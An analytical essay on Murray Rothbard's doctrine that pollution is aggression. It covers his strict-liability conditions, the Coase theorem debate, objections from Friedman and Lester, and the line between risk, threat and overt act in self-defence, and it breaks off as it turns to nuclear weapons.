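# Rothbard's pollution doctrine and whether mere risk counts as aggression

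## Rothbard's theory of rights and the pollution problem

Murray Rothbard (1926–1995) was an American economist and political philosopher, and a central figure in the American libertarian movement. The encyclopedia entry *Rothbard, Murray (1926-1995)* describes his system as a combination of anarchism grounded in natural law and the economics of the Austrian school, which treats costs and values as matters of individual judgement. In 1982, while a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of New York, he published *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, a long article that sets out a general theory of when one person may use the force of law against another. On this theory, courts may act only against a physical invasion of a person or property, or against an overt act, meaning conduct that has begun an attack. The victim must prove who did it, to the standard of a criminal trial. Courts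 may not act against conduct that merely makes an invasion more likely.

### Self-ownership, first use and aggression

Rothbard's *For a New Liberty* (1973) presents two axioms as the whole foundation of libertarianism. The first is that everyone owns their own body, and the second is that everyone owns the previously unused natural resources they first transform by labour.

In the chapter *Property and Exchange*, Rothbard argued for self-ownership by eliminating the alternatives. If people do not own themselves, then either one class of people owns another, which treats the owned as less than human, or everybody owns an equal share of everybody else. In a world of two billion people, each person would own one two-billionth of every other, nobody could do anything without everyone else's prior approval, and the human race would quickly perish. Rothbard gave little attention to the possibility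 that people own themselves subject to some duties to others. He answered that if complete ownership by others would be fatal, any step towards it must also be bad for mankind, which does not follow.

Rothbard borrowed his account of how people come to own things outside the body from John Locke. A sculptor who shapes unowned clay mixes labour with it and so owns the statue. Likewise, whoever first clears and farms a field owns it and may sell it, give it away or leave it to an heir. Aggression can't be identified without some account of ownership, because the use of force alone does not show who the aggressor is. If X snatches a watch from Y, X may be a thief, or may be taking back a watch that Y stole.

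With property titles settled, Rothbard could state the non-aggression principle, which he called an axiom: nobody may aggress against anyone else's person or property. He defined aggression as starting the use or threat of physical violence, and treated the word as a synonym for invasion, so a quiet trespass counts as aggression, just as a punch does. He made no exception for governments, so he called taxation robbery and conscription slavery.

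Rothbard also made no exception for good results. Suppose a society believes that redheads are agents of the Devil and gets great satisfaction from executing the few it finds. A utilitarian who adds up satisfactions might have to approve. Rothbard's libertarian would oppose the executions however much satisfaction they produced. This position creates a problem with pollution, because the factories that pollute also make things that people want.

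### The vocabulary of tort

Rothbard wanted pollution disputes to go to court as torts, which are wrongs for which the injured party may sue. If smoke from a factory blights the orchard next door, for example, the farmer can sue the owner for damages or an injunction. Damages are money for the harm, in this case the value of the lost fruit. An injunction is a court order to stop or refrain from an act, in this case an order to stop sending smoke over the orchard. A factory that owes only damages can keep polluting if it pays for the harm each year, but under an injunction it has to stop unless the farmer agrees to let it continue.

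Courts also need a rule for harm that nobody intended. Under negligence, people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability they pay for the harm they caused, however careful they were. Rothbard gave the example of Smith, who shoots at an attacker in self-defence and hits Brown, a bystander. A negligence court would not hold Smith liable if the shot was reasonable. A strict liability court would make Smith pay Brown, but Smith could then sue the attacker. Rothbard favoured strict liability because he thought "reasonable" too vague to be a legal test and because negligence leaves people like Brown without compensation.

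Besides its effect on bystanders, the choice between negligence and strict liability changes how courts treat risk. In a negligence case, a judge must decide how dangerous the conduct was and whether the risk was justified. Under strict liability, the judge instead decides who caused what harm. This is harsher on people whose acts cause harm, and it gives a court much less basis for judging an act that has not yet caused any.

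### Pollution as plain aggression

The non-aggression principle is harder to apply to pollution than to punches or burglaries. Smoke can cross a neighbour's boundary without anyone intending harm, it comes from work that benefits thousands of people, and it may have many sources and be breathed by a great many people. A libertarian who forbids it seems to forbid industry, but one who tolerates it because industry is useful lets usefulness override a right, which Rothbard said must never happen.

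Rothbard took up the problem when pollution was a major public concern. Earle and Yonk (2024), in *Conservation, Ecology, and Growth in For a New Liberty*, place his book in the context of the first Earth Day in April 1970, the founding of the US Environmental Protection Agency that December and the Clean Water Act of 1972. Rothbard sided with the victims of pollution but opposed the new regulators.

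"Air pollution that injures others is aggression pure and simple," Rothbard wrote, and he equated it with arson. The pollutants he listed included smoke, sulphur oxides and nuclear fallout. He blamed judges for polluted air. Earlier common law had let a victim of harmful smoke sue for damages and an injunction. On his account, American courts deliberately weakened that protection during the nineteenth century, until a factory could pollute freely so long as it was not much worse than similar factories. He found the same reasoning in *Antonik v. Chamberlain* (1947), where an Ohio court refused to stop a private airport near Akron from disturbing its neighbours, partly on the ground that the community might lose a valuable asset.

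Rothbard rejected the defence that clean production costs factories more. He called it as reprehensible as the argument, before the American Civil War, that abolishing slavery would raise the cost of growing cotton, and he also thought it bad economics. If the first courts to deal with trucks had let them drive across people's lawns whenever that eased traffic, the transport system would now be built around driving on lawns, and its defenders would say that modern life depended on it. Rothbard argued that courts had treated smoke in just this way, so industry had never had a reason to develop cleaner methods. Injunctions would give it one, and the polluting firms' customers would pay for cleaner production instead of the firms' neighbours having to put up with the smoke.

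Rothbard disagreed with free-market economists about pollution as much as he did with the left. Milton Friedman and his followers wanted government to weigh the costs and benefits of pollution, decide how much to allow, and enforce the decision with licences, taxes or payments to firms. To Rothbard, that meant officials would decide how much invasion people must put up with. He preferred the view of the libertarian engineer Robert Poole, who wrote that factory owners whose sulphur dioxide damages someone's lungs have aggressed against that person as much as if they had broken his leg.

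Read literally, the 1973 remedy is very broad. An Econlib commentary on the chapter asks whether a total ban would make breathing and speaking into aggression, since nobody gets consent before sending carbon dioxide and sound waves at other people. The question is especially awkward for Rothbard because he had rejected universal co-ownership on the ground that nobody could act without everyone's permission, and a ban on every unconsented emission would come close to the same result. The words "that injures others" give him a way to exempt harmless emissions, but the chapter does not settle how sure a court must be that an emission has injured anyone.

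### The six conditions of 1982

The Cato Journal article settles it, heavily in the defendant's favour. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* keeps the principle that polluting another person's air is aggression and that the aggressor is strictly liable. It then attaches six conditions:

1. The polluter must not already hold a homestead easement, a right to go on emitting a given amount, earned by having emitted it before the neighbours' property was developed. An airport that has long sent a certain level of noise over empty fields may keep doing so when houses go up there.
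2. Visible smoke and foul smells are aggression in themselves, but for an insensible emission, one that nobody can see, smell, feel or hear, the plaintiff must prove actual harm.
3. The burden of proof lies on the plaintiff.
4. The plaintiff must show strict causality, running from this defendant's acts to this plaintiff's injury.
5. The proof must hold beyond a reasonable doubt, where an ordinary civil court asks only whether the claim is more likely true than not.
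6. There is no vicarious liability. Only those who committed the deed pay, so an employer does not answer for an employee's tort unless the employer directed it.

Rothbard's treatment of sulphur dioxide shows how the two texts differ. In the book, he used Poole to equate the gas in someone's lungs with a broken leg. In the article, he quoted Milton Katz, a writer on tort liability, who observed that sulphur dioxide often plays a part in emphysema, that cigarettes may also cause the disease, and that a plaintiff who had proved the pollution would still have to prove what caused the illness. The two positions are consistent, because the harm still counts as an injury but the victim must now prove who caused it. Rothbard conceded that where several polluters act separately, plaintiffs held to this standard would generally "accomplish very little". His theory also ruled out an agency acting for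 them, because he regarded every statute and regulation on the subject as an invasion of rights.

So the right Rothbard asserted in 1973 still exists in theory, but most people who hold it can no longer enforce it. Rothbard openly accepted this because he thought a court that convicts on weak evidence also commits aggression, by using force against someone who may be innocent.

### The dispute with Coase and Demsetz

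The article's main opponents are two economists, Ronald Coase and Harold Demsetz, rather than environmentalists. Their work suggested that it might not matter much who is invading whom. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal. Smoke harms the neighbour, but stopping the smoke harms the factory, so somebody must decide which of them may harm the other. He then showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach the same use of resources whichever of them held the right. Economists call this result the Coase theorem, and Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, ranks it among the most influential and controversial ideas in economics since the Second World War.

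Coase's main example was cattle straying into crops. Rothbard restated Coase's argument with an example in which a railroad's smoke does $100,000 of damage to a farmer's orchard and a device would stop the smoke.

| Price of the device | If the farmer holds the right | If the railroad holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | The railroad installs it, which is cheaper than paying $100,000 in damages | The farmer pays the railroad between $80,000 and $100,000 to install it |
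| $120,000 | The railroad pays $100,000 in damages and goes on smoking | The farmer puts up with the smoke, since stopping it costs more than it saves |

The cheap device goes in and the dear one does not, whatever the court decides. The ruling changes only who pays.

Rothbard answered that who pays matters a good deal to the farmer and the railroad, even if an economist is indifferent to it. He added that the fate of the orchard could still depend on the court. Suppose the farmer loves the orchard and would want $1 million to give it up. If the court gives the farmer the right to stop the smoke, the farmer gets an injunction and the railroad will not pay enough to have it lifted, but without that right the farmer cannot raise the $1 million needed to stop the smoke.

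The last step fails on Rothbard's own figures. To stop the smoke, the farmer needs only enough money to have the device installed, which is $120,000 in the more expensive case, rather than $1 million. If the farmer has that much, the device gets installed under either ruling, so Coase's result holds. It fails for a farmer who values the orchard at $1 million but cannot raise $120,000.

Block (1977) pressed a similar case in *Coase and Demsetz on Private Property Rights*, an article Rothbard cited. Demsetz replied that holding the right simply makes a person richer, so the outcome may differ with the ruling and still be efficient either way. Thirty years into the debate, Brooks (2007), in *Toward a Clarification of the Block-Demsetz Debate on Psychic Income and Externalities*, found mistakes on both sides but agreed with Block on the main point. If the owner's loss exceeds the price of the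 device and only a lack of cash prevents the bargain, the garden (a flower garden in this version) dies and the outcome is not efficient.

Rothbard did not need to win the argument about efficiency, because he rejected efficiency as a standard. He held that costs are subjective to each person, so nobody can measure them or add the farmer's to the railroad's, and a court has no social total to minimise. He also argued that efficiency means using means well towards given ends, and people's ends conflict. Even if social efficiency did mean something, he added, Coase and Demsetz had not explained why it should decide who owns what. This last objection seems to me the strongest, because it holds even if costs can be measured. The claim that they can't be measured is harder to reconcile with Rothbard's own system, which depends on awards of damages. A judge who awards damages for a blighted orchard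 must put a figure on someone else's loss. Rothbard could fairly reply that compensating one victim is different from adding up everybody's losses, but the judge would still need that figure.

Rothbard was less than fair to Coase on one point. Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and said that when bargaining is costly, the initial assignment of rights affects how well the economy works. He gave smoke that reaches a vast number of people as an example of a problem too costly for a single firm to manage, and he was willing to consider direct regulation of it. Medema (2021), in *Non-welfarism in the Early Debates over the Coase Theorem*, notes that Coase did not expect negotiation to work for large-scale pollution, and that Coase ended his article by saying such choices should rest on more than market value.

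The remaining disagreement is about reciprocity. Coase sees the factory and the neighbour as getting in each other's way, while Rothbard sees one of them as an aggressor and thinks a court can tell which by looking at whose boundary the smoke crossed and who was there first. Many non-libertarians were also drawn to this view. Medema describes how the economist E. J. Mishan, who had at first welcomed Coase's analysis, came to argue that the two sides' claims may be symmetrical in economics but not in ethics, and that there is something wrong with making the victim pay.

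Rothbard's answer fits smoke because smoke enters other people's property. But steam locomotives also threw sparks, and most sparks burned nothing. An economist can deal with this risk by averaging, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $100,000 fire counts as $1,000 of damage on every run. Rothbard could not use that method because he denied that anyone can measure and add such costs. He could still ask whether a fire had crossed a property boundary, but on ninety-nine runs out of a hundred none does. If only invasion is wrong, it is unclear whether an act that merely risks invasion is wrong too.

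## What counts as a physical invasion

In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard argued that an act is an invasion only if it causes something to physically cross the boundary of a person's body or property. He offered this test as a replacement for John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to do anything that does not harm others. Rothbard considered "harm" far too vague to decide when the law may use force.

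### Invasion and harm

Rothbard used an example to separate harm from physical invasion. Jim is courting Susan and is about to win her hand when Bob wins her instead. Bob has done Jim great harm, perhaps more than a thief could, but has not touched Jim or anything Jim owns. Rothbard asked whether Jim could get an injunction against Bob's very existence if harm were enough to justify legal action.

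In the other example, A sells razor blades successfully until B brings out a better blade, coated with Teflon to prevent cuts, and the value of A's property falls. Rothbard argued that A should not be able to stop B, because owners have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value. The value depends on what other people choose to pay, so a right to a certain value would be a right to other people's money. Rothbard agreed that people who shave would suffer if A could stop B, but he did not base his argument on that. He applied the same reasoning about value to reputation, which consists of opinions in other people's minds, and so he wanted to abolish the law of libel and slander.

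An invasion also need not cause harm. Spitting in someone's face or pulling off someone's hat may leave no injury, but Rothbard agreed with the courts that both are batteries. He quoted Chief Justice Holt's 1704 remark that "the least touching of another in anger is a battery." For pollution, this means that homeowners can sue if smoke from a new factory drifts over their gardens, even if no plants die, but not if the factory only lowers the price of their houses.

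### Smoke, radio waves and radiation

Courts had long divided such cases between two torts. Trespass is a physical entry onto someone's land, and the owner can sue without showing damage. Nuisance is an interference with the use of land, and the owner must show damage. William Prosser, whose handbook on torts Rothbard relied on, gave felling a tree across a neighbour's boundary as an example of trespass, and keeping the neighbour awake with the noise of a rolling mill as an example of nuisance. Gases and fine dust traditionally counted as nuisances because nobody could see an object enter. By 1960 a federal court had suggested that this reason was out of date, since instruments could now measure the particles.

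Rothbard saw a difficulty with relying on instruments, since they also detect radio waves and every broadcaster would therefore be trespassing on every property within range. He used the human senses instead, writing that "what counts is whether the senses of the property owner are interfered with." A car on someone's lawn takes up space the owner cannot then use, whereas a radio wave takes up none and the owner never notices it. He therefore narrowed his definition of an invasion to a boundary crossing that interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property.

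Rothbard therefore held that smoke and smells are invasions in themselves, while emissions people can't sense are invasions only if they are proved to cause harm. If scientists found that radio waves cause cancer, the waves would be invading the victims' bodies, and a court could stop them once a victim had proved the harm. Rothbard treated low-level radiation the same way, since every person and object gives it off and banning it would mean outlawing the human race.

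This brings back the notion of harm that Rothbard had set out to replace. A smell is an invasion as soon as it crosses the boundary, but an odourless gas is one only if it also injures someone. Rothbard could fairly reply that he means bodily or material injury here, not the sort that Bob did to Jim. But his theory still has two tests for invasion, and which one applies depends on whether people can see or smell what crosses.

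### Who was there first

A plaintiff whose complaint meets the test for invasion may still lose to a polluter who was there first. In Rothbard's example, an airport has homesteaded the right to make X decibels of noise, much as a farmer homesteads a field, so people who later move nearby can sue only over noise above X. If the houses had been there first, the airport would be liable for all of its noise.

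Rothbard thought courts had usually got this wrong. In *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), a London physician bought a property in 1865 next to a confectioner (Rothbard called him a pharmacist) who used a mortar and pestle. Ten years later the physician built a consulting room near the boundary, found the vibrations unbearable and won an injunction. Rothbard called such results unjust, because the vibrations had come before the consulting room. The judges had reasoned that the physician could not have sued earlier, when the vibrations bothered nobody, and that people should not lose a right by failing to stop something they had no power to stop.

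The judges' point is awkward for Rothbard because the vibrations had been crossing land that already had an owner. An airport can be the first user of the air over land that nobody owns, but Rothbard gave the easement to anyone who pollutes before the neighbours' property "was developed". Owners who leave a meadow undeveloped could then lose the right to quiet there without knowing it, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute right to property.

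Rothbard found a better precedent in *Bove v. Donner-Hanna Coke* (1932), where a New York court refused to close a coke oven across the street from the plaintiff's home. The court said she had chosen an industrial district knowing that its air was dirty and more factories would come. Rothbard praised this reasoning, but it protects more pollution than his theory does, because an easement covers only what a polluter was already emitting and gives no right to factories that arrive later.

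An example of how the rules combine is a factory that emits smoke, a radio signal and an odourless carcinogen, all at constant levels. One family was living next door before the factory opened, and another has since settled on land that was unowned when it opened.

| Emission | Family that settled before the factory | Family that settled after it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | An invasion. The family can get an injunction and damages without proving an injury. | Lawful. The factory has an easement for this amount of smoke. |
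| Radio signal | Lawful, unless the family proves that it does harm. | Lawful, unless the family proves that it does harm. |
| Odourless carcinogen | Lawful until someone proves that it caused an illness, then an invasion. | Lawful on the wording of the easement rule, but probably an invasion if someone proves an illness. |

The verdict on the radio signal is the same for both families because owning land does not give anyone ownership of the radio waves that pass over it. Whoever first broadcasts on a frequency owns it as far as the signal reaches, so a neighbour who jammed the factory's signal would be the invader. But the factory would be the invader if the older family had already been using that frequency.

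The last case is harder because Rothbard said two different things. He made every claim against pollution subject to the polluter's easement, which he called an "ineluctable right". But he also said that a court could stop a broadcaster whose waves had provably harmed a neighbour, even if the broadcaster had homesteaded the frequency. The second view fits his theory better, because a factory that was the first to use the air above an empty field was still not the first to use the lungs of people who moved there later.

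### Lasers and flashlights

The best-known challenge to this doctrine comes from David Friedman, an economist and, like Rothbard, a libertarian anarchist. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (Friedman 1995), he points out that nobody wants a neighbour to fire a thousand-megawatt laser at their front door, but hardly anybody minds a neighbour's flashlight, although both send photons across the boundary and differ only in how many. If owners have an absolute right to decide what enters their property, they could forbid the flashlight too, and even the carbon dioxide in their neighbours' breath.

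Friedman argues that the simple principle implies this, though he does not suppose that any libertarian wants it. He also argues that the obvious repairs have serious drawbacks. If only "significant" violations count, a defender of taxation can say that taxes do not significantly injure people who get public services in return, and the principle no longer settles whether taxation is a violation. Friedman extends the argument to small risks, such as those of flying an aeroplane.

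An essay published by FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, defended Rothbard by citing the passage on radio waves. On this account, a physically harmless quantity of photons is not an invasion. The defence works for radio, but a flashlight differs because people can see its beam. If smoke is an invasion in itself because the neighbours can see it, the beam seems to be one too. Rothbard could answer that the beam does not interfere with anyone's use of their land. But then visibility is no longer the test, and someone has to decide how much light counts as interference.

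Friedman's own rule allows any light that people can see but not feel. He bases it on treating ownership as a bundle of separate rights. The right to decide whether light crosses a fence is useful to the owners on both sides, so it could go into either bundle, and he would put it where it is worth most and make it easy to trade. He takes the same view of the facts of *Sturges*, in which a candy factory's vibrations disturbed a physician's new consulting room. He sees two activities that don't fit side by side, rather than one person injuring another. This is Coase's position, which Rothbard had rejected.

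The words "use or enjoyment" cause a further difficulty. Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, asks who but the owner can say what interferes with the owner's enjoyment. If an owner lies awake for fear that radio waves cause cancer, Rothbard, who holds that value is subjective, seems to have no basis for denying that something interferes with that owner's enjoyment. Zwolinski also examines how Rothbard and two other libertarian philosophers, Robert Nozick and Eric Mack, try to avoid a ban on nearly everything. All three aim at some principle of "live and let live", but he finds that none entirely succeeds.

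Rothbard can partly answer this by saying that the owner's distress comes from a belief about the waves, just as Jim's comes from Susan's choice, and that a loss of peace of mind is not a physical invasion. But it is hard to say what makes a bad smell an invasion, other than that the person who smells it dislikes it. Most smells injure nobody, and people disagree about which are foul.

The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* discusses a similar owner, who dreads other people's photons and will not accept any payment for them. The column considers the political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen's answer that people must breathe, eat and keep warm to survive, and move about freely to lead a normal life. Because they have no reasonable alternative to sending some carbon dioxide and germs towards others, they do no wrong and owe little or no compensation. This justifies breathing,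 but the column observes that what counts as a normal life depends heavily on social convention, and many libertarians are unwilling to let convention decide what rights people have.

### Undetected trespass and the law of trifles

J. C. Lester, a libertarian philosopher who agrees with Friedman that there is a real problem here, objected that if the senses decide what is an invasion, someone who walks across an absent owner's land and leaves no trace would seem to do nothing wrong. In *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011*, he remarks that most libertarians think an undetected trespass is still a trespass and undetected damage is still damage. Radio waves physically pass through people's houses and bodies whether or not anyone notices, so in his view Rothbard had decided to allow some invasions rather than refined the idea of invasion.

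Rothbard can answer the case of the walker, who takes up space on the land, if only for a minute, but only by relying on the owner's exclusive possession, regardless of what the owner can perceive. Damage is a harder case for him. Block (2019), in *Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory*, asks why anyone should call something damage if the victim cannot perceive it and it does no medical harm. Only the second condition matters, because an odourless carcinogen can go unperceived for years and still be damaging because of the medical harm it does.

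Block had first answered Friedman in 2011 with the legal maxim *de minimis*, which holds that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A court would throw out a suit over one molecule of carbon dioxide, regardless of the theory of property. On the range between a flashlight and a laser, he observed that the colours of the rainbow also shade into one another, yet people can still tell red from violet.

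Lester thinks the maxim helps in practice but doesn't answer the objection in principle. Friedman's point was that an absolute right forbids a flashlight beam and a laser beam equally, even if people can tell them apart. A small violation is still a violation even when a judge ignores it. Rothbard's own examples also make the maxim awkward for his followers. He insisted that pulling off someone's hat is a legal wrong, though it is clearly a trifle.

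In his 2019 reply, Block took the stronger position that an ordinary flashlight cannot violate property rights at all. He left the grey area somewhere between the flashlight and the laser to the courts, which must also settle an age of consent. He added that low-level radiation also comes from bricks, well water and human bodies, so it can hardly be an invasion. Lester (2021), in *Libertarian Philosophy Versus Propertarian Dogma*, replied that radiation from the ground differs from radiation from a device that somebody has switched on. He also found it arbitrary to say that a small enough aggression is not an aggression. He would rather call the flashlight a tiny imposition and tolerate it, because forbidding it would impose far more on the person holding it.

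Lester seems right about the logic. Block can leave borderline cases to judges, but they need some basis for deciding where aggression begins, and the non-aggression principle gives them none until they know what counts as aggression. In practice they would probably ask what a reasonable neighbour should have to put up with, a question Rothbard wanted to keep out of court.

### The exception for noise

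Rothbard recognized that his general rule would make every audible sound from next door an invasion, but he held that only "excessive" noise is a wrong, "however vague the concept". He approved of the courts' rule that a noise must be unreasonable and must disturb a person of ordinary sensibilities, given the district, the time of day and how people carry on the activity. In a footnote, he limited this exception to noise and kept the stricter rule for visible smoke and foul smells.

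Yet he had rejected "reasonable" as a legal test for self-defence, and in the same article he criticised a Georgia court that in 1919 had excused air pollution "so far as reasonably necessary to the enjoyment of life". He treated noise differently because, he argued, life itself homesteads an easement for it, and people who move to a town must expect some. But his other easements belong to a particular polluter and cover the amount emitted before the neighbours came, whereas an easement that belongs to life in general has no such owner or limit. The same argument would cover smoke from kitchen stoves and hearths, which people have lived with for as long as they have lived with noise.

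Still, the exception is sensible, because the strict rule would let any resident stop all noise on a street. It also suggests that Rothbard, too, could not base a whole law of emissions on boundary crossings alone.

### Too strict and too lenient

In the Econlib commentary on the 1973 book, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the 1982 article had "for practical purposes" undone the right that the book proclaimed. If a million people pollute at once, nobody can prove that any one of them caused a particular injury, so all of them can keep polluting. Caplan concluded that Rothbard moved awkwardly between the extremes of a total ban and almost no control.

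The charge is right about a city full of invisible exhaust but overstated when applied to smoke with a known source. The older family in the example above still has the right of 1973. It has to prove only that the smoke reaches its land and comes from that factory. It need not show any illness, and the factory cannot defend itself by arguing that it took reasonable care or that its products are useful.

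Rothbard also had a partial answer on cars. He thought it hopeless to sue each driver and wrong to sue the manufacturer, but in his ideal society the roads would be private. People living nearby could then sue one road owner instead of a million drivers, and the owner would have a reason to keep dirty cars off the road. Holding the owner liable is hard to reconcile with Rothbard's rule that only those who commit the deed pay, because the owner emits nothing. And if the exhaust is insensible, the residents still have to prove that it made them ill.

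The two accusations against the doctrine concern different parts of it. The doctrine threatens industry because it treats every visible or smelly emission as an invasion and gives each earlier neighbour an injunction against it. Friedman describes a factory whose fumes three thousand people can occasionally smell. The factory could never buy permission from all of them, since a single holdout can block the deal, so he suggests letting them collect damages instead. Rothbard's rule would give each of them a veto if they had been there first.

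Rothbard's rules allow nearly all other pollution, because easements protect old factories and anyone who complains of an insensible emission bears the burden of proof. A new factory could even move from the strict rule to the lenient one by filtering the soot and smell out of its exhaust and leaving in an odourless carcinogen. Its neighbours would lose their automatic right to an injunction and would have to wait until one of them fell ill and could prove the cause.

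## When a danger becomes a threat that may be stopped

Rothbard allowed people to defend themselves once an attack has begun, even if nothing has touched them yet. Someone facing a gunman need not wait to be injured, whereas the factory's neighbours must. Rothbard therefore had to distinguish beginning an attack from merely being dangerous, and he held that an attack begins with an overt act.

### The overt act

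Rothbard took this distinction from the law of assault. A battery is unwanted contact with someone's body, whereas an assault makes someone expect a battery at any moment. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he agreed with the courts that insults, vague threats about the future and merely possessing a weapon are not assaults. The threat must be immediate, and some action must accompany it. He preferred "apprehension" to "fear" because victims who know a blow is coming but are too brave to be afraid should still be able to sue.

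In Rothbard's main example, Smith, who has an abnormal fear of frowns, sees Jones frowning across the street, sincerely believes that Jones is about to shoot him, and shoots Jones first. Rothbard held that Smith is the aggressor, because a frown does not begin an attack. If Jones had pointed a gun at Smith, Smith could justly have fired at once.

Other mistakes are far more understandable than Smith's. In *Courvoisier v. Raymond*, decided by the Colorado Supreme Court in 1896, a Denver jeweller named Auguste Courvoisier had shot a special policeman, Edwin Raymond, in the abdomen. According to the case's entry in H2O, an open online casebook, people had broken into Courvoisier's shop at night and he had driven them off by firing into the air. Raymond then approached, said he was an officer and told Courvoisier to stop shooting, but Courvoisier took him for one of the intruders.

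The jury found for Raymond, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. As Rothbard told it, the judges thought Courvoisier had acted as a reasonable man would. Rothbard sided with the jury. He argued that Raymond, who had attacked nobody, would have had the right to shoot Courvoisier in self-defence if he had been quick enough, and that Courvoisier was therefore the aggressor.

People who strike first therefore do so at their own peril. Rothbard applied the same rule to the police in a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), which Mises Daily also published as *The Right to Self-Defense*. Under this rule, police officers who beat a suspected murderer to get information go free if the suspect turns out to be guilty, but otherwise they have committed criminal assault.

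Rothbard quoted the libertarian legal scholar Randy Barnett to explain what makes an act overt. Barnett wrote that when a crime is less than certain, people may use force only against an overt act that goes beyond remote preparation. The act must be "more than 'risky'". The person must have the specific intent to commit a crime, and the act must "directly tend in some substantial degree to accomplish it".

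Rothbard reported in a footnote that Barnett had since withdrawn the words about specific intent, and that the test was whether the action constituted a crime or tort. Barnett's argument in *The Justice of Restitution* may explain the change. He wrote that punishing a person for an evil mind would presuppose that others have a right to that person's thoughts.

Withdrawing the intent requirement fits strict liability, but it weakens Rothbard's formula, because intent was the clearest difference between an attacker and someone who is merely careless. His replacement defines an overt act as conduct that constitutes a tort, which is circular, because he needed the overt act to explain when conduct becomes a tort before it touches anyone. The only remaining test is whether the act tends directly and substantially towards the harm, and a judge can hardly apply it without estimating how likely the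 harm was.

Rothbard wanted to keep such estimates out of the law. In *The Ethics of Liberty*, he insisted that a threat be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and he put the burden of proof on whoever uses defensive force. He feared that any looser test would excuse tyranny. Supporters of Prohibition had argued that drinking makes people more likely to commit crimes, so banning alcohol was self-defence. By the same reasoning, he wrote, if a lack of vitamins makes people irritable and irritable people commit more crimes, everyone should have to take vitamins.

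Both examples involve unnamed people who might later choose to commit unnamed crimes. They are less persuasive against acting on a danger that has a known source and known victims and could cause harm without anyone making a further choice.

### Risk, preparation, threat and attempt

Rothbard's examples separate four things that people often run together.

| | Example | May Smith use force at the time? | Can Smith sue afterwards? |
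|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Jones keeps a loaded gun at home. | No | No |
| Preparation | Jones buys a gun in order to kill Smith and learns Smith's route home. | No | No |
| Threat | Jones points the gun at Smith. | Yes | Yes, for assault |
| Attempt | Jones fires at Smith and misses. | Yes | Yes, if Smith knew of the attack or the shot invaded Smith's property |

Smith may use no force against Jones until Jones points the gun. From then on, Smith may kill him, because Rothbard rejected the rule that defenders may use only "reasonable" force. He argued from risk, saying that victims cannot know whether an attacker will stop short of murder. Rothbard let victims assume the worst as soon as an attack begins, but he gave the probability of harm no weight before then.

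Rothbard gave no weight to preparation either. Barnett had described laws against possessing burglars' tools as a shortcut for prosecutors who cannot or will not prove a burglary, and Rothbard added that prosecutions under such laws would always be illegitimate.

Failed attempts are a problem for Rothbard because he wanted to replace criminal law with tort law, and a failed attempt may leave no injury to sue over. The legal scholar Richard Epstein used this point to argue for keeping criminal and tort law separate. Rothbard thought Barnett had answered it conclusively. Barnett argued that most failed attempts are themselves smaller invasions. An attempted murder is usually an assault and battery, and an attempted burglary is usually a trespass. Even if an attempt involves no such invasion, the victim's fear makes it an assault if the victim learns of it. That leaves only attempts nobody knows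 about, which no legal system can prosecute.

This answer does not cover attempts that the victim learns of later. Suppose Jones shoots at Smith in a public park and misses, Smith notices nothing, and a witness tells him the next day. By then Smith has no imminent battery to expect, so on Rothbard's definition there was no assault, even though people know exactly what Jones did. Rothbard could count the fear Smith feels the next day, but he had said that an assault requires an imminent threat.

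### The blind man, the timer and the dam

A similar problem arises if the victim is blind and the gunman has not yet fired. Matt Mortellaro, a defender of Rothbard's legal theory, argued that pointing a gun at a blind man is not a threat unless the man can know about it. In *Reply to Matt Mortellaro on "Block's Paradox"*, Block (2009) answered that it is a threat, because the man's bodyguard would be justified in shooting the gunman. Rothbard did allow people to call on others to defend them. But Block's argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove, since the bodyguard may shoot only if the gunman has already begun an attack.

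Block's verdict is still surely right. Rothbard described a threat by both the victim's expectations and the attacker's conduct, and only the attacker's conduct can explain why the blind man has a right to protection. But bad intentions are not enough. Block agreed with Mortellaro that people who secretly stick pins in a doll, or pray for an enemy's death, commit no crime.

If Jones plants a time bomb in Smith's house, he has trespassed and Smith may remove it. The case is harder if Jones buries the bomb on his own land, beside the fence, with the timer set for a year. Nothing has crossed the boundary, and a harm due in a year is not immediate in the ordinary sense. But Jones has nothing left to do, whereas a gunman who has taken aim must still pull the trigger. If pointing the gun is an overt act, starting the timer should be one too. "Immediate" would then have to mean that the harm needs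 no further decision, rather than that it will come soon. Rothbard did not say this, but it fits his examples of alcohol and vitamins, where the harm depended on what people later chose to do.

On that reading, a leaking dam looks much like the bomb. Suppose the owner built it for irrigation, and engineers agree that it will burst within a week and flood a village. The flood will happen without any further decision by anyone. The owner means no harm, but Barnett's withdrawal removed intent from the test. If the dam bursts, the owner will be strictly liable.

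Rothbard would probably still have called the dam a mere risk. When he criticised building codes, he described builders as innocent if their buildings had not collapsed. The villagers would then have to wait for the dam to break before they could act. Gordon (2014) reports in *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War* that Epstein made a similar complaint about foreign policy, warning that if the United States acts only on direct threats, "it may be too late." Epstein wanted early strikes against groups such as ISIS, whose intentions a government has to guess. The complaint is stronger for the dam, because engineers can inspect a crack.

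If the leak already sends a trickle of water onto one villager's field, that is a physical invasion even if it does no damage, and the villager may act to stop it. A neighbour whose field is still dry has no such right of their own and could only come to the villager's aid, though the flood will drown them both.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear bomb in somebody's basement would also seem to be a mere risk. Rothbard held that simply possessing a weapon is not an assault, and he recognised an absolute right to bear arms. But he had earlier written very differently about nuclear weapons.

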